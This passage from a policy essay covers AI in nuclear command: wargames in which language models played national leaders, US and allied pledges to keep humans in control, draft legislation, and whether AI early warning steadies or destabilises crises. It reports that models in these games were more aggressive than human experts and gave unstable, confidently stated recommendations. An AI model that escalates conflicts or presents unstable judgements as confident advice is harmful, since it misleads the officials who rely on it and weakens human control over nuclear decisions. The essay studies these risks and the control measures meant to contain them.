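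These studies don't show what an American nuclear command system would do. Payne's models played the leaders, while in the United States only the president can order a nuclear attack. All the models were general-purpose versions that companies have since replaced, and a military version would have its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. An earlier game about a US-China crisis compared models with national security experts, and Payne notes that the models were significantly more aggressive.

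The games also do not test the central claim about a flash war, because they proceed in turns, with no leader trying to catch up. At most, they provide suggestive evidence about whether *g* might be above one. They are relevant to software that drafts options for people. An officer who asks a model for advice once and gets a confident answer has no way of knowing that a second request might have produced the opposite recommendation.

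### Promises of human control

The United States has promised several times to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. It pledged this with Britain and France in 2022, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The defense act for fiscal 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Getto writes that the Trump administration rolled back the understanding with Xi. But in May 2026 the administration told a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" means the pledge covers advice to the president as well as the launch.

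The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements similar to the US pledge by the other four nuclear powers the treaty recognises, and by India and Pakistan. None of these statements explains how much a person must do. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds little clarity about what "human in the loop" or "human control" means to each government. An officer who reads a computer's assessment to the president is arguably a human in the loop for informing the decision. For this reason, Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient.

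The United States opposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, adopted in December 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution asked nuclear-armed states to make sure that humans keep ultimate control. American policy already promised this, so the vote shows resistance to outside rules more than a wish to automate nuclear command.

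Congress may turn part of the promise into law. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft, unlike a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would not prohibit AI from helping to select nuclear targets. The full Senate had not passed the bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

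The committee's ban would forbid something that no administration has said it wants to do. It would still be useful, because a later president could drop a policy statement without asking Congress. But it would allow AI to interpret the warning data and write the list of options, the uses that worry most of the critics. Kimball wants governments to go further by physically separating AI warning software from launch systems and keeping AI out of nuclear target selection. He also wants automatic "firebreaks" that block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it, much as the five-second pause stopped the futures market.

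### Whether better information could steady a crisis

Many nuclear dangers come from leaders knowing too little, and AI might help with that. Software that compared several sensors could have shown Petrov's commanders that they were looking at sunlight. In the imaginary strait, it might have found the faulty sensor within a minute, before either president heard a misleading report. Faster analysis could also give a president 15 minutes to decide instead of 10.

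People on both sides of the debate accept some of this. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate, but he thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has published a post arguing that nuclear powers could make the world safer with AI early warning if they introduce it responsibly, although Getto, writing for the same blog, wants AI kept out of nuclear command entirely. The disagreement is therefore mostly about using AI for advice and warning, and the unstable answers that Jensen and colleagues found are a problem for Peters's proposal.

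The literature may also make the idea look less popular than it is. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) found that most of the recent writing on the subject was negative. But that survey used a chatbot to search for articles and left out those by the US military, which probably includes many of the idea's supporters.

A more accurate warning system can still increase the risk of disaster if leaders trust it too much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old system produces one false alarm a year and leaders would act on one in 1,000 of them. The yearly risk of disaster is then one in 1,000. If a new system cuts false alarms to one every ten years, but its good record makes leaders willing to act on one in 50, the yearly risk rises to one in 500. The new system is safer only if leaders would act on fewer than one in 100 of its false alarms.

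Similarly, a president gains five extra minutes only if the other side does not use its own software to attack five minutes sooner. A country that can suddenly see all of its rival's missile launchers may feel calmer, but the rival then has a new reason to fire first.

The Pentagon could test part of this by running its own officers through simulated false alarms of an attack, giving only some of them an AI assistant, and counting how many in each group believed the attack was real. The alarms could resemble the one in November 1979, when a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack that did not exist.
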